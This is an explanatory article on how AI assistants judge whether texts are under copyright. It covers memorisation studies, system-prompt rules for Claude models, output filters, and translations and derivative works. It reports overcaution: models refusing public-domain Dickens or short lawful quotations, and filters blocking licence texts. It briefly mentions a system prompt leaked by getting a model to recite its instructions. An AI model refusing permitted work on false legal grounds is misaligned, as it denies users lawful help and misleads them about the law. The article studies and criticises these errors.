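# Can language models tell which texts are protected by copyright?

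## Copyright, the public domain and the two errors an assistant can make

Copyright gives authors, or whoever takes over their rights, legal control over the copying, adaptation and distribution of their works. It lasts for a limited number of years, called the term, which most countries count from the author's death. When the term ends in a country, the text enters the public domain there, and anyone in that country may copy it. Whether a text is protected or in the public domain matters whenever a user asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to reproduce, continue or translate it.

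Suppose a user asks an assistant for the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Charles Dickens published in 1859. The novel is in the public domain worldwide, so the assistant should provide the page. The user then asks for the first page of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a bestseller that Emily Henry published in 2025. Copyright protects that novel, so it is hard to justify reproducing a full page without permission for someone who merely wants to read it.

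Language models have both refused to reproduce public domain text and reproduced copyrighted text. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 declined to give the first thousand words of a Dickens novel because that would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material". It also reports that Meta's Llama 3 wrote out the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when asked for the first hundred words. Both models are now old, but these are still the two errors to look for.

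### What copyright protects

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, U.S. copyright covers original works that an author has fixed in a lasting form, such as on paper or a disk. A work is original if a human author created it independently and with a minimal degree of creativity, so many blog posts and private letters qualify. The owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies and prepare derivative works, which are new works based on the old one, such as translations and adaptations. A request to translate a chapter of Henry's novel therefore raises much the same problem as a request to type it out.

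Copyright covers expression, roughly the author's words and their arrangement, but not the ideas or facts that the words convey. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* gives the example of a book about a new system for processing food, where copyright prevents others from copying the author's explanation but not from using the system. The same circular describes a recipe for Caesar salad dressing that the Office would refuse to register because its list of eleven ingredients and few terse instructions contain too little creative authorship. An assistant can therefore explain the argument of a protected book, or report the facts in it, in new words. It can also write something new in an author's general style.

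Fiction complicates this, because rewording a text does not always avoid copying its protected expression. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes a range in US law from "thin" to "thick" protection. A news article that mainly conveys facts has thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. A novel with developed characters has thick protection, so even a heavily reworded version can infringe if it copies the distinctive characters and the structure of the story. A chapter-by-chapter retelling is therefore much less safe than a two-sentence plot summary, which is safe by any reading.

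In the United States, copyright mostly does not cover very short pieces of text, and the Copyright Office will not register names, titles, slogans or other short phrases. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) points out that European law, by contrast, protects even a short extract from a novel if the extract is its author's own intellectual creation, and has no general exception for trivial amounts.

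Protection is also automatic. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General*, a work is protected from the moment its author creates it in fixed form, and registration is voluntary. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars member countries from requiring any formality before they protect one another's works.

A copyright notice is the line with the © symbol, a year and a name. American law used to require it. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice* explains, a work published before 1 March 1989 without a notice generally lost its US protection, though a later law restored the rights in many foreign works. The notice is optional for newer works, so a recent text without one may still be protected. A notice also doesn't prove that the whole text is protected, because owners add it themselves without anyone's approval, and it may cover only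 part of a book. In a new paperback of Dickens, for example, it may cover only the introduction and notes.

The mistaken inference appears even in research on AI. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) tested 12 models that read both images and text, giving them copyrighted material with and without its copyright notice. The paper describes the version without a notice as presenting the content as if it were in the public domain. For a recent book, that is legally wrong. A model that copied more freely when the notice was missing would be reacting to a cue that doesn't affect whether copyright protects the text.

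### Protection, lawful use and company rules

Assistants tend to merge three questions: whether copyright protects the text, whether the law allows this particular use anyway, and whether the company behind the assistant permits it.

A text's legal status, meaning whether copyright protects it, depends on the country and the date. Each country applies its own copyright law. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by including in their test material 20 bestselling books that some countries protect and others do not.

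Supplying a copyrighted text can be lawful. Haviv and colleagues list three conditions for infringement in US law: the material is protected expression, someone has copied it, and no exception applies. Finding that a text is copyrighted settles only the first. The owner may also have given permission, called a licence, to a single publisher or to the whole world. Copyright protects Wikipedia's articles, for example, but an open licence lets anyone copy them on certain conditions.

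Without a licence, the user has to rely on an exception. The best known in the United States is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, research and parody. Courts decide it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Elsewhere, quotation is often the more important exception. The Berne Convention allows quotations from works lawfully available to the public if they follow fair practice, are no longer than their purpose justifies and name the source and author.

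Under Mueller and colleagues' strict reading of the European version, a quotation must appear in a newly written text and serve it, for instance by illustrating a claim or supporting an opinion, so quotation marks alone are not enough. On this reading, an assistant can probably quote a sentence from Henry's novel in a paragraph that discusses her prose, but giving that sentence as its entire answer is more doubtful.

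No fixed word limit guarantees that reproducing a protected text is lawful. Mueller and colleagues reject a 50-word limit from earlier research because it rests on common practice, which has no legal force in Europe. Their own experiments use a limit of 160 characters, taken from a German statute on platforms for user uploads. Under that statute, staying within the limit only creates a presumption that an exception applies, and only if further conditions are met.

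One of the refusals that Mueller and colleagues print confuses whether a book is protected with whether it may be quoted. A user had asked GPT-4 to quote a sad situation from the self-help book *You Can Heal Your Life*, with as much text as possible. GPT-4 answered that it could not provide verbatim quotes because the book was copyrighted. The book is copyrighted, and refusing a very long extract was reasonable. But the stated reason would rule out any quotation from a protected book, which is not the law in any country that follows the Berne Convention.

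The company's permission is a separate matter. A company may forbid long passages from any book, including Dickens's novels, if it finds a blanket rule easier to apply than judging each text. In that case, the assistant should not tell the user that copyright protects Dickens's novels.

### Three routes into the answer

Text can reach an assistant's answer from the model's training, from the user's own message or from the web.

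Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce text from its training data word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes it from extraction, which happens when the model produces the memorised text. Researchers usually count a match as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words, because shorter matches can arise by chance. This threshold is a scientific standard for detecting memorisation and does not make shorter passages free to copy.

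Memorised text can also be slightly inaccurate. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. The output occasionally skipped a line, and in one place it followed the wording of editions from before 2004.

Cooper notes that if a user pastes in the opening sentence of *Harry Potter* and asks for it back, the repetition is not evidence of memorisation, because the model is only copying from its instructions. The user may have written the pasted text, hold a licence to it, or have no rights in it, and the assistant often cannot tell which. A translation, unlike a repetition, gives the user new text, and the Berne Convention gives the author the exclusive right to translate the work or authorise a translation until copyright expires.

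With retrieval, a search tool fetches a web page and adds its text to the model's input. The assistant then has some evidence that it would not have from memory, such as the page's address, the edition and perhaps a licence statement. It still has to judge that evidence, because some web pages contain pirated novels, and being able to open a page does not give anyone permission to republish it.

Whether a text comes from training, a paste or a search result affects how accurate it is and what the assistant can find out about it, but not its legal status. A page of Henry's novel is protected expression in all three cases.

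### Why familiarity is no guide to status

Neither a model's ability to recite a text nor the text's fame shows whether copyright protects it. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books, with some exceptions. By one of their measures, they could extract about 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book word for word, in short stretches, from the larger version of Llama 3.1. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel that is also under copyright, was 0.38%. They could extract essentially nothing from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which appeared after the model's training, except the standard wording of the copyright notice and some popular quotes.

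Heavily memorised books also include public domain works by Lewis Carroll, F. Scott Fitzgerald and James Joyce. The main thing the memorised books have in common is popularity. Cooper and colleagues think that very popular books probably appear many times across the internet, and therefore in training data, though they doubt that duplication fully explains Llama 3.1's memorisation. Haviv and colleagues stress that a distinctive work does not lose copyright protection by becoming widely known.

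George Orwell's *1984* is perhaps the clearest example of why memorisation can't show on its own whether a text is protected. Llama 3.1 has memorised effectively the whole novel, which is in the public domain in Britain but still under copyright in the United States. Recognising a passage does help an assistant name the work, and then identify its author and dates, which the copyright status depends on.

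Liu et al. and Mueller et al. both warn that a model that reproduces little protected text may be complying with copyright or may just have memorized the text poorly. To distinguish the two, Mueller et al. compared 20 protected books with 20 in the public domain. An assistant that cannot recall a Victorian novel accurately should give that, rather than copyright, as its reason for not reciting it.

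### The two errors and who pays for them

Overrefusal means refusing to supply a text, or part of one, that the assistant could lawfully supply. Underrefusal means supplying protected text without permission or a legal exception.

| | Supplying the text is lawful | Supplying the text is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant supplies it** | Correct answer: the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* | Underrefusal: whole chapters of *Great Big Beautiful Life* for a user who wants to avoid buying it |
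| **The assistant refuses** | Overrefusal: declining Dickens as "copyrighted", or declining one sentence of Henry's for a review | Correct refusal: declining those chapters and offering a short summary |

The columns divide requests by whether supplying the text is lawful, not by whether the book is protected, so refusing to quote one sentence of a protected novel can count as an overrefusal.

Overrefusal mostly harms users. The harm is usually small, because someone who wants the first page of a Dickens novel can find it elsewhere in a minute. It is greater for a teacher preparing a class or a translator working through a long public domain text. A refusal that cites copyright also leaves the user with a false belief about the law.

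Underrefusal harms the copyright owner first. The central worry, which Cooper calls market substitution, is that a copy is close and complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying the original. One page of a novel can rarely replace the original, but the full text of a short poem easily could. The company may also have to pay statutory damages, which Cooper and colleagues say can reach $150,000 per infringed work in the United States. It is less clear how courts will divide responsibility between the company and the user. Haviv and colleagues cite a case about remote video recording in which the court held that the subscribers who chose the programmes, not the service, had made the copies. Cooper and colleagues think the case against the developer is stronger when a simple prompt is enough to produce the infringing text.

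A company that considered only its own legal risk would have reason to refuse too often, because unnecessary refusals mostly harm users.

### What a calibrated judgement would be

Claude 3's answer about Dickens was wrong, and it also failed to express any doubt. An assistant is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated assistant gives each of a large set of texts a 90% chance of being in the public domain in a given country, about 90% of them are.

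A calibrated assistant could be close to certain about the copyright status of the two novels at the start. An American magazine story from 1950 is harder, since its status may depend on whether anyone filed a renewal, the second registration that older US works needed to stay protected after 28 years. The assistant should give a middling probability that the story is protected before checking the renewal records, and revise it after searching them.

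An assistant needs to distinguish public-domain texts from protected ones as well as be calibrated. If half the texts in a set were in the public domain, an assistant that answered "50%" for every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would not help anyone tell which texts were protected. What the assistant should do also depends on how much text it would supply. An 80% probability that a poem is in the public domain might justify supplying two lines of it but not the whole collection it appears in.

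## How assistants decide today

Whether an assistant supplies a text depends mostly on the habits its model learned in training, the written rules its company gives it, and output filters. The filters are separate programs that check an answer and can block it before the user sees it. An assistant with a search tool could look up a work's copyright status, but none of these three mechanisms depends on a lookup. Users often can't tell which of the three caused a refusal.

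### Habits learned in training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. If those examples include refusals to type out recent bestsellers, the model learns to refuse similar requests. Requests for the first page of a Dickens novel and the first page of an Emily Henry novel look almost the same. Only the author and the date differ, so the model can distinguish the requests only if it has learned that these matter.

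Legal status therefore affects the decision indirectly, through what the model has learned about the work. This is probably what went wrong when Claude 3 refused to supply text by Dickens. The model had almost certainly learned that Dickens was a Victorian, but its habit of refusing did not depend on that fact.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company released in January 2026 and uses in training, Claude should care about creators' rights and not help anyone infringe them. The constitution also states that most engagement with existing works, including analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate.

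Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should willingly discuss a famous song but decline to give its full lyrics, which are likely to be under copyright. It may supply a short excerpt, such as a few lines of a poem, if it names the source and the excerpt has a legitimate purpose and does not effectively replace the original.

Both documents separate discussion and short quotation from wholesale copying, much as the law does. Neither explains how to find out whether copyright protects a particular text. A model could follow either one and still refuse to reproduce Dickens's novels if it wrongly treated them as protected.

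### Claude's written rule on lyrics, poems and books

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its assistant before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's published prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps. Updates to them do not apply to the API, which other developers use to build products on Claude.

Claude Fable 5's system prompt of 9 June 2026, published in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has no rule about reproducing existing texts. The 1 September prompt for its successor, published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has a long rule that forbids Claude to write out lyrics, poems or extracts from books and articles, "in whole or in part". The ban also covers a song's chorus, a poem's last lines, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes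 as their own song.

The prompt exempts "song lyrics and poems first published before 1929", and gives a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria as examples. Claude trusts its own knowledge of a work's date over the user's word, and declines if it is unsure of the date. Once it has declined, it also declines narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offers to describe or analyse the work instead.

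The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the two prompts in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Willison doubts that the rule's timing was a coincidence, because it appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over training on song lyrics. That is a reasonable guess, though the prompt doesn't include a reason for the rule.

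Willison also tried an example from the prompt's section on pictures, in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Fable 5.1 declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, in almost the same words as the prompt's sample answer. This was a single trial of a case written into the prompt, but it suggests that the model can follow the prompt very closely, so gaps in the wording could affect what users get.

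### How the rule compares with copyright law

The table applies the published rule literally to requests made in 2026. It shows what the wording implies, and Claude's actual answers may differ.

| Request | Legal position | Literal result of the rule | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Keats ode | Public domain | Supply | Correct |
| First page of *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859) | Public domain | Decline | Overrefusal |
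| Lyrics of "I Got Rhythm" (1930), for a user in the United States | Public domain there | Decline | Overrefusal |
| Italian words of "O mio babbino caro" (1918), for a user in Italy | Protected there | Supply | Underrefusal |
| One sentence of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, for a review | Protected, but quotation is probably lawful | Decline | Overrefusal |
| Full lyrics of a 2025 hit, for a fan | Protected | Decline | Correct |

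The ban covers passages from books, but the exception covers only lyrics and poems. Read literally, the rule requires Claude to refuse to reproduce the first page of any novel, however old. Claude may well infer that Anthropic didn't mean to withhold Dickens, but that isn't in the published rule.

The next paragraph of the same prompt, on pictures and designs, handles this better. It exempts "public-domain works" of any date and specifies that a studio's modern redesign of such a work is not itself in the public domain. That wording never goes out of date and can apply in any country, but the model has to judge a work's status itself, whereas a fixed year is easy to apply and easy for Anthropic to check.

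In 2026, works published before 1931 are generally out of copyright in the US, and the cutoff moves forward a year each January. The prompt's cutoff of 1929 was correct in 2024, but it now excludes lyrics and poems from 1929 and 1930 that Americans may freely copy, including "Singin' in the Rain" from 1929. The gap is small, but it will grow by a year every January unless Anthropic updates the rule. The prompt already gives Claude the current date, so Anthropic could have told Claude to calculate the cutoff. The rule also excludes later American poems that lost protection early because nobody renewed their copyright.

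A single cutoff year can't be right in every country, as one of Anthropic's own examples shows. "O mio babbino caro" comes from Puccini's opera *Gianni Schicchi*, which premiered in 1918. Puccini died in 1924, but Giovacchino Forzano, who wrote the words, lived until 1970. Italy protects a work for 70 years after its author's death, so the words stay under copyright there until the end of 2040. The prompt would have Claude supply them to a user in Milan as readily as to one in New York. Anthropic was right to specify the Italian libretto, though, because an English translation may have a later copyright of its own.

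**Quotation and permission.** The rule bars reproduction "in part", which rules out the short quotations that copyright law often allows. It is therefore stricter than Anthropic's constitution, which counts brief quotation among the legitimate uses of existing work. The rule also makes no exception for licensed texts. Read literally, its ban on reproducing articles covers Wikipedia, so Claude should decline to reproduce a passage from a Wikipedia article despite its open licence.

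The ban on quotation and the lack of guidance on old prose are probably the differences that matter most to users. People are likely to ask for a line from a recent book or a page of a classic novel far more often than for a lyric from 1929 or 1930.

The prompt is more permissive in other places. It does not mention translation, which can also infringe copyright. It forbids drawing known characters, on the ground that a character is "protected on its own", yet allows Claude to write fiction about existing characters. US law can protect a distinctive character in prose too, as Haviv and colleagues explain in their account of thick protection. A long new story about a recent novel's hero could therefore carry more legal risk than one quoted sentence, even though the prompt allows only the story.

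### Whose evidence counts

Claude has good reason not to accept a user's word as proof of a text's date, because a user who wants a protected text has a motive to misstate the date and Claude usually can't check it. But the rule gives the user's word no weight when it conflicts with the model's memory, which may also be wrong. For example, a librarian reading the date from a title page has better evidence than a model that only partly remembers the poem.

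The instruction about pasted lines is presumably aimed at people who pass off a famous song as their own, but it could also affect songwriters who want their own draft typed out with corrections, if Claude mistakes the draft for a published song. By contrast, the prompt allows a person's own artwork.

Declining whenever Claude is unsure also ignores how unsure it is and how much text the user wants. Suppose a calibrated assistant gives each of ten poems an 80% chance of being in the public domain. If it declines all ten, it will on average refuse eight that it could lawfully supply to withhold two that are protected. That may be reasonable for whole poems, but it is harder to defend for two lines of each.

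The instruction to keep declining makes an early mistake harder to correct. It is meant to stop users from getting a protected song by asking for one line at a time, but a narrower request is sometimes lawful even when the original was doubtful. For example, someone who is refused a whole poem might then reasonably ask for a single line to discuss in an essay.

The prompt also has different rules for questions about the law and requests for text. For legal questions, Anthropic tells Claude to provide factual information and to note that it isn't a lawyer. Claude could therefore correctly tell an American user that the lyrics of "I Got Rhythm" are in the public domain and then, under the 1929 rule, decline to print them. In that case, it should attribute the refusal to a company rule, because citing copyright would contradict its earlier answer.

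However, a blunt rule is easier to test and to explain to a court than an instruction to apply copyright law. Anthropic could keep most of that simplicity and avoid several of the errors in the table with three small changes: add prose to the exception, calculate the year from the current date, and allow short quotations in a discussion of the work.

### Different rules for different Claude models

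The rule also depends on which Claude model the user has selected. The 24 July prompt, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), contains no ban on lyrics or book passages. The refusal instructions in the 30 October and 9 November versions, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), contain no such ban either. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to help by default and to decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm.

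A user who switched from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 in the same app would thus move to a model with no published rule of this kind, although the text's legal status would not change. Training, an unpublished instruction or a filter could still prevent Opus 5 from supplying the text.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It is unclear whether the new model's prompt keeps the 1929 line, so the analysis above may apply only to Fable 5.1.

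The published prompts are also incomplete. They list an "ip_reminder", presumably short for "intellectual property reminder", among the messages that Anthropic may send Claude when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) fires or some other condition is met. They don't include the reminder's contents or what triggers it. The reminder was already on the list for Fable 5, before Anthropic added the written ban.

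Other instructions depend on which features are switched on. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt doesn't mention, the model described extra blocks of instructions, including some for web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence that such blocks exist, but there is also evidence from a leak. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) examines leaked tool instructions that Anthropic left out of its published prompts for an earlier generation of Claude.

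Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a leaked copy of the fuller Fable 5 prompt, obtained by getting the model to recite its instructions. The search rules in it reportedly keep quotations under 15 words and bar lyrics and poems. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic's rules in June already restricted what Claude could repeat from web pages, and the September rule extended the restriction to text from the model's memory or the user's message.

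### Output filters

Some companies try to prevent copying with output filters, which compare an answer with existing text and block the answer if enough of the wording matches. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has offered such a filter. When turned on, it compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match.

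A match shows that the same words exist elsewhere, but not when the author died, whether anyone renewed the copyright or what the owner permits. A company could make the filter compare answers only with protected works, but someone would then have to judge the status of every work in the collection for each country and keep those judgements up to date. The filter would still not recognise a lawful quotation.

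Developers who use Claude sometimes receive an error saying that a content filtering policy blocked the output. Anthropic has said these blocks are meant to prevent Claude from reproducing existing material. Users have reported such blocks after asking for the text of standard open-source licences, which set out how people may use a piece of free software.

Copyright protects the text of the GNU General Public License, but its publisher allows anyone to copy it word for word. Programmers routinely need the exact text because they include the full licence with their software. A paraphrase would be no use to them, so a filter that blocks exact copies prevents an assistant from helping.

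Google's Gemini models have a similar mechanism. When it stops an answer, the developer receives the label RECITATION as the reason. Users have reported such stops on government documents and on their own files. US copyright does not cover works that federal employees write as part of their jobs. Other governments' documents may be protected, though often under a licence that allows copying. Users may own the copyright in their own files.

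These reports show that filters sometimes block lawful copying, but not how often, because people complain when a filter blocks their licence file and have no reason to post when it works properly. Filters can also let through a protected text that is missing from the comparison collection.

Users can learn little about a text's legal status from a filter's message. Someone who sees RECITATION might conclude that the document is under copyright, when the program has detected only matching words. Copilot has also offered an option that shows where matching code appears and under what licence, so the user can check whether copying is allowed.

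Anyone judging an assistant should try to separate these causes. An error message, or an answer that breaks off mid-sentence, suggests a filter. A polite explanation suggests training or a written rule. Running the same request through the API can help, because the published app prompt does not apply there. This is only a rough guide, since the training and filters remain and developers can add their own prompts.

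### ChatGPT's refusals to imitate named authors

Companies can also change which requests an assistant refuses without announcing the change. In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing requests to imitate the style of named authors, including Dickens.

Copyright does not explain this, because it does not protect an author's general style. Even Dickens's own text is out of copyright, so copyright can hardly forbid a new paragraph that merely sounds like him.

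The refusal is therefore a product rule, and users can't infer legal status from it. OpenAI had announced a narrower rule for pictures in March 2025, saying its new image generator would refuse to imitate living artists. That rule also went further than copyright requires, but it would not have covered an artist who died in 1870.

No Latency's audit covered 35 responses from five chatbots, an average of seven each. That is enough to show that a chatbot refused a particular request, but too few to estimate a refusal rate reliably, and later changes to the products could make the results outdated. Anyone repeating the audit should record the date, model, app and exact request, and should count refusals to imitate a style separately from refusals to supply an existing text.

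## Identifying the exact text and everyone who contributed to it

An assistant often can't tell from a title alone whether it may supply a text, because several people may have written the words the user wants. The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, points out that Louisa May Alcott's *Little Women* is in the public domain but Greta Gerwig's film adaptation is not. Suppose a user asks for Amy's speech about marriage from *Little Women*. The user probably means the speech in which Amy calls marriage an economic proposition. Gerwig wrote that speech for the 2019 film, and it isn't in the novel. An assistant that checked only Alcott's dates would wrongly treat it as free to copy.

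An assistant can avoid this mistake by identifying the text in three steps:

1. Name the work, meaning its title and original author.
2. Name the version, such as a particular translation, edition or adaptation, with its year.
3. List everyone whose words appear in the requested passage: the author, and perhaps a translator, an editor or the writer of an introduction.

Each contributor to a passage may have a copyright with its own term. The passage is in the public domain only if every contribution to it is.

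The list of contributors should cover only the requested passage. A user who wants the first page of chapter one from a new paperback of *A Tale of Two Cities* is asking only for Dickens's words, even if a professor's introduction and notes are under copyright. But a user who asks for "the first page of the Penguin edition" could mean the introduction.

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the federal copyright statute, treats each version of a work as a separate work. When authors intend to merge their contributions into an inseparable or interdependent whole, the result is a joint work. Two novelists who write a book together therefore share one copyright, but Dickens and the professor do not. The European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC*, which harmonised copyright terms, similarly gives a named author's identifiable contribution to a collective work its own term.

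A title page is usually good evidence of who contributed. German law presumes that the person named as the author on published copies is the author unless someone proves otherwise (German Federal Ministry of Justice, *Act on Copyright and Related Rights*, 1965). But web copies often leave out the translator's name. An English text of a Tolstoy novel has a translator, even if the page names only Tolstoy.

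### What a translator's copyright covers

In US law, a translation is a derivative work, and so is a set of editorial revisions or annotations that together amount to an original work. Under section 103(b) of the U.S. Code, the copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added and doesn't lengthen the protection of the older material. The House of Representatives report printed with the section describes this point as commonly misunderstood.

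In a translation, the added material includes almost all of the wording, because the translator takes the story, characters and order of events from the original but chooses the English words. Anyone may therefore translate an ancient poem again, but copying a recent translation requires permission or a copyright exception.

European law reaches much the same result. The Berne Convention, as given in Knowledge Ecology International's *1971 revision of Berne* (1971), protects translations as original works "without prejudice to the copyright in the original work". Germany protects a translation separately if it is the translator's own intellectual creation.

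Samuel Butler published a prose translation of Homer's *Odyssey* in 1900 and died in 1902. Emily Wilson published a verse translation in 2017. Butler begins by asking the Muse to tell of "that ingenious hero", and Wilson begins with "Tell me about a complicated man." "Ingenious" and "complicated" both translate the Greek adjective *polytropos*, which literally means something like "of many turns".

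| Text | Whose words | Status in the United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Greek poem | Homer | Public domain |
| The 1900 prose translation | Butler | Public domain |
| The 2017 verse translation | Wilson | Protected |
| The introduction to the 2017 translation | Wilson | Protected |

A user who asks for "the opening of the *Odyssey* in English" hasn't specified a translation, so the assistant can supply Butler's and name it. Refusing because modern translations are under copyright would be unnecessary. The assistant should, however, refuse to supply several pages of Wilson's translation, even though Homer is ancient, unless the user has permission or an exception applies.

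The assistant also has to produce the version it names. Butler used Roman names, such as Ulysses and Minerva. If a text attributed to Butler has Odysseus and Athena instead, either a later editor changed it or the model has mixed Butler's text with someone else's.

The copyright status of a Bible verse depends on the translation. The King James Version of 1611 is in the public domain in the United States and most other countries, but in the United Kingdom the Crown still controls its printing under a royal prerogative separate from ordinary copyright. The New International Version (NIV) is a twentieth-century translation, most recently revised in 2011, and the Bible society Biblica owns its copyright. In John 3:16, God gives "his only begotten Son" in the King James Version and "his one and only Son" in the NIV.

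A request for John 3:16 names the verse but not the version. An assistant can safely supply the King James text in the United States, and it can usually supply the NIV verse too. The NIV's standard permission lets people quote up to 500 verses without asking, provided that they don't quote a complete book of the Bible, such as the Gospel of John, and the verses make up less than a quarter of the work that quotes them. The last condition suits a book or a sermon better than a chat reply, which may contain little except the verse. Even so, refusing a single verse would be hard to justify because it is so short.

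Copyright in a revised text covers only what the revision adds. The New King James Version of 1982, for example, keeps nearly all the 1611 wording of John 3:16 but changes "whosoever believeth" to "whoever believes" and capitalises the pronouns for God. The publisher's copyright does not cover the wording kept from 1611. An assistant that accidentally supplied this verse instead of the 1611 one would mislabel it but copy almost no wording that was new in 1982.

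### When the model makes the translation

An assistant can also make its own translation from Homer's Greek. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* (1984), an older edition of its manual, explains that anyone may freely use public domain works in translations. The assistant's translation therefore does not infringe any rights in Butler's or Wilson's translations, unless it copies from them.

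That exception matters because a model may have learned the poem largely from existing translations. If a user asks for a new translation and the model begins "Tell me about a complicated man", it has almost certainly repeated Wilson's opening. Those six words alone would rarely matter legally, but if the next twenty lines also match, the model has supplied Wilson's translation as if it were a new one.

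Some overlap between independent translations is unavoidable, since a plain Greek sentence has only a few natural renderings in English. Shared distinctive choices, such as an unusual adjective, a reordered sentence or the same line breaks, are better evidence of copying. A human translator accused of copying can defend themselves by showing that they had never read the earlier version, but an AI company can't use that defense if its model trained on that version.

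A model's translation may not add a new copyright owner. In *Originality in Thin Spaces*, the Bucharest law professor Diaconiță (2026) treats AI output as mostly unprotected, and US copyright requires a human author.

When the original is still protected, the Berne Convention gives its author the exclusive right to translate it (IPPT, *Article 8*). If a user asks for a chapter of Emily Henry's novel in Spanish, the model's translation may therefore infringe even if every Spanish sentence is new.

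Tests for memorisation won't detect this kind of copying if they look only for the original's wording. An output filter won't detect it either, unless the texts it checks against include a Spanish edition with similar sentences. An assistant that relied on a filter without such an edition could refuse to recite a page of the novel in English and then supply the same page in Spanish.

German law is somewhat more lenient about private translations. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's published version, section 23 requires the author's consent to publish or exploit an adaptation. Making one without publishing or exploiting it requires consent only in certain cases, such as films and buildings. Someone who translates a chapter for private use is therefore in a better legal position than someone who posts the translation. It is less clear how this applies to a company that sells translations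 to millions of users through an assistant.

### When the older work is still protected

A newer version can also depend on an older work that is still under copyright. A well-known American example is *Rear Window*, Alfred Hitchcock's 1954 film of a short story by Cornell Woolrich.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Stewart v. Abend*, Woolrich assigned the film rights in 1945 for the story's first 28-year term. He also promised to renew the copyright and assign the film rights for the second term. Quimbee's *Stewart v. Abend* traces those rights to the company that made the film, which Hitchcock and the actor James Stewart had formed.

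Woolrich died in 1968, before he could renew the story's copyright. A trust renewed it in 1969 and assigned the renewal rights to Sheldon Abend, a literary agent. The film's owners kept distributing the film, and Abend sued. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled for Abend, six to three. According to O'Connor Library's *Justice O'Connor, For the Court*, the Court held that Woolrich's agreement to permit the film did not bind his successors.

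The film had its own copyright, but that did not entitle its owners to keep using Woolrich's story. The same reasoning applies when the newer work has lost its copyright. *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946) lost its US copyright when nobody renewed it, and television stations showed it freely for years. In 1993, Republic Pictures used its rights in the underlying short story, along with the *Stewart* decision, to regain control of the film. An assistant that checked only whether the film's copyright was renewed might supply the full script as public domain text.

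Translations raise the same problem. Suppose an American publisher issued an English translation of a French novel in 1950 and never renewed the translation's copyright. The translator's contribution may be in the public domain in the United States while the French novel is still protected there. Copying the English text would then also copy the novelist's protected story and characters.

Unauthorised translations can be even more misleading. According to the House report in the U.S. Code, someone who unlawfully translates a novel gets no copyright in the translation. A fan translation of a recent Japanese novel may therefore have no copyright of its own, but the novelist's copyright still covers it, so it isn't in the public domain.

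### A series that is partly free

A character's name can be as ambiguous as a title. Arthur Conan Doyle published 56 stories and four novels about Sherlock Holmes between 1887 and 1927. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014) that the novels and 46 of the stories were already in the public domain in the United States. The last ten stories were still protected, with copyrights due to expire between 2018 and 2022.

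Leslie Klinger co-edited an anthology of new stories inspired by Holmes. The publisher paid Doyle's estate $5,000 for a licence, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*. When Klinger planned a sequel, the estate threatened to prevent its distribution. It argued that Holmes and Watson were complex characters whom Doyle kept developing until the end, so the last ten stories kept the characters as a whole under copyright.

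The court disagreed. According to Mondaq's *Judge Posner Solves Sherlock Holmes Copyright Case*, changing characters in later stories cannot extend the copyright in their earlier versions. Writers could use Holmes and Watson as they appeared in the stories whose copyright had expired. Only the features Doyle added in the last ten stories, such as Holmes's late fondness for dogs, stayed protected.

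As with translations, a later copyright covers only what the later work adds. All the Holmes stories are now in the public domain in the United States, but only some of Agatha Christie's Hercule Poirot books are, as was once true of Holmes. *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) is in the public domain there, while *Murder on the Orient Express* (1934) is not. An assistant asked by an American user for "a chapter of a Poirot novel" should choose one of the early books. If the user wants a new story about Poirot, the assistant can use the character as Christie wrote him in those books, but should leave out distinctive details from the later ones.

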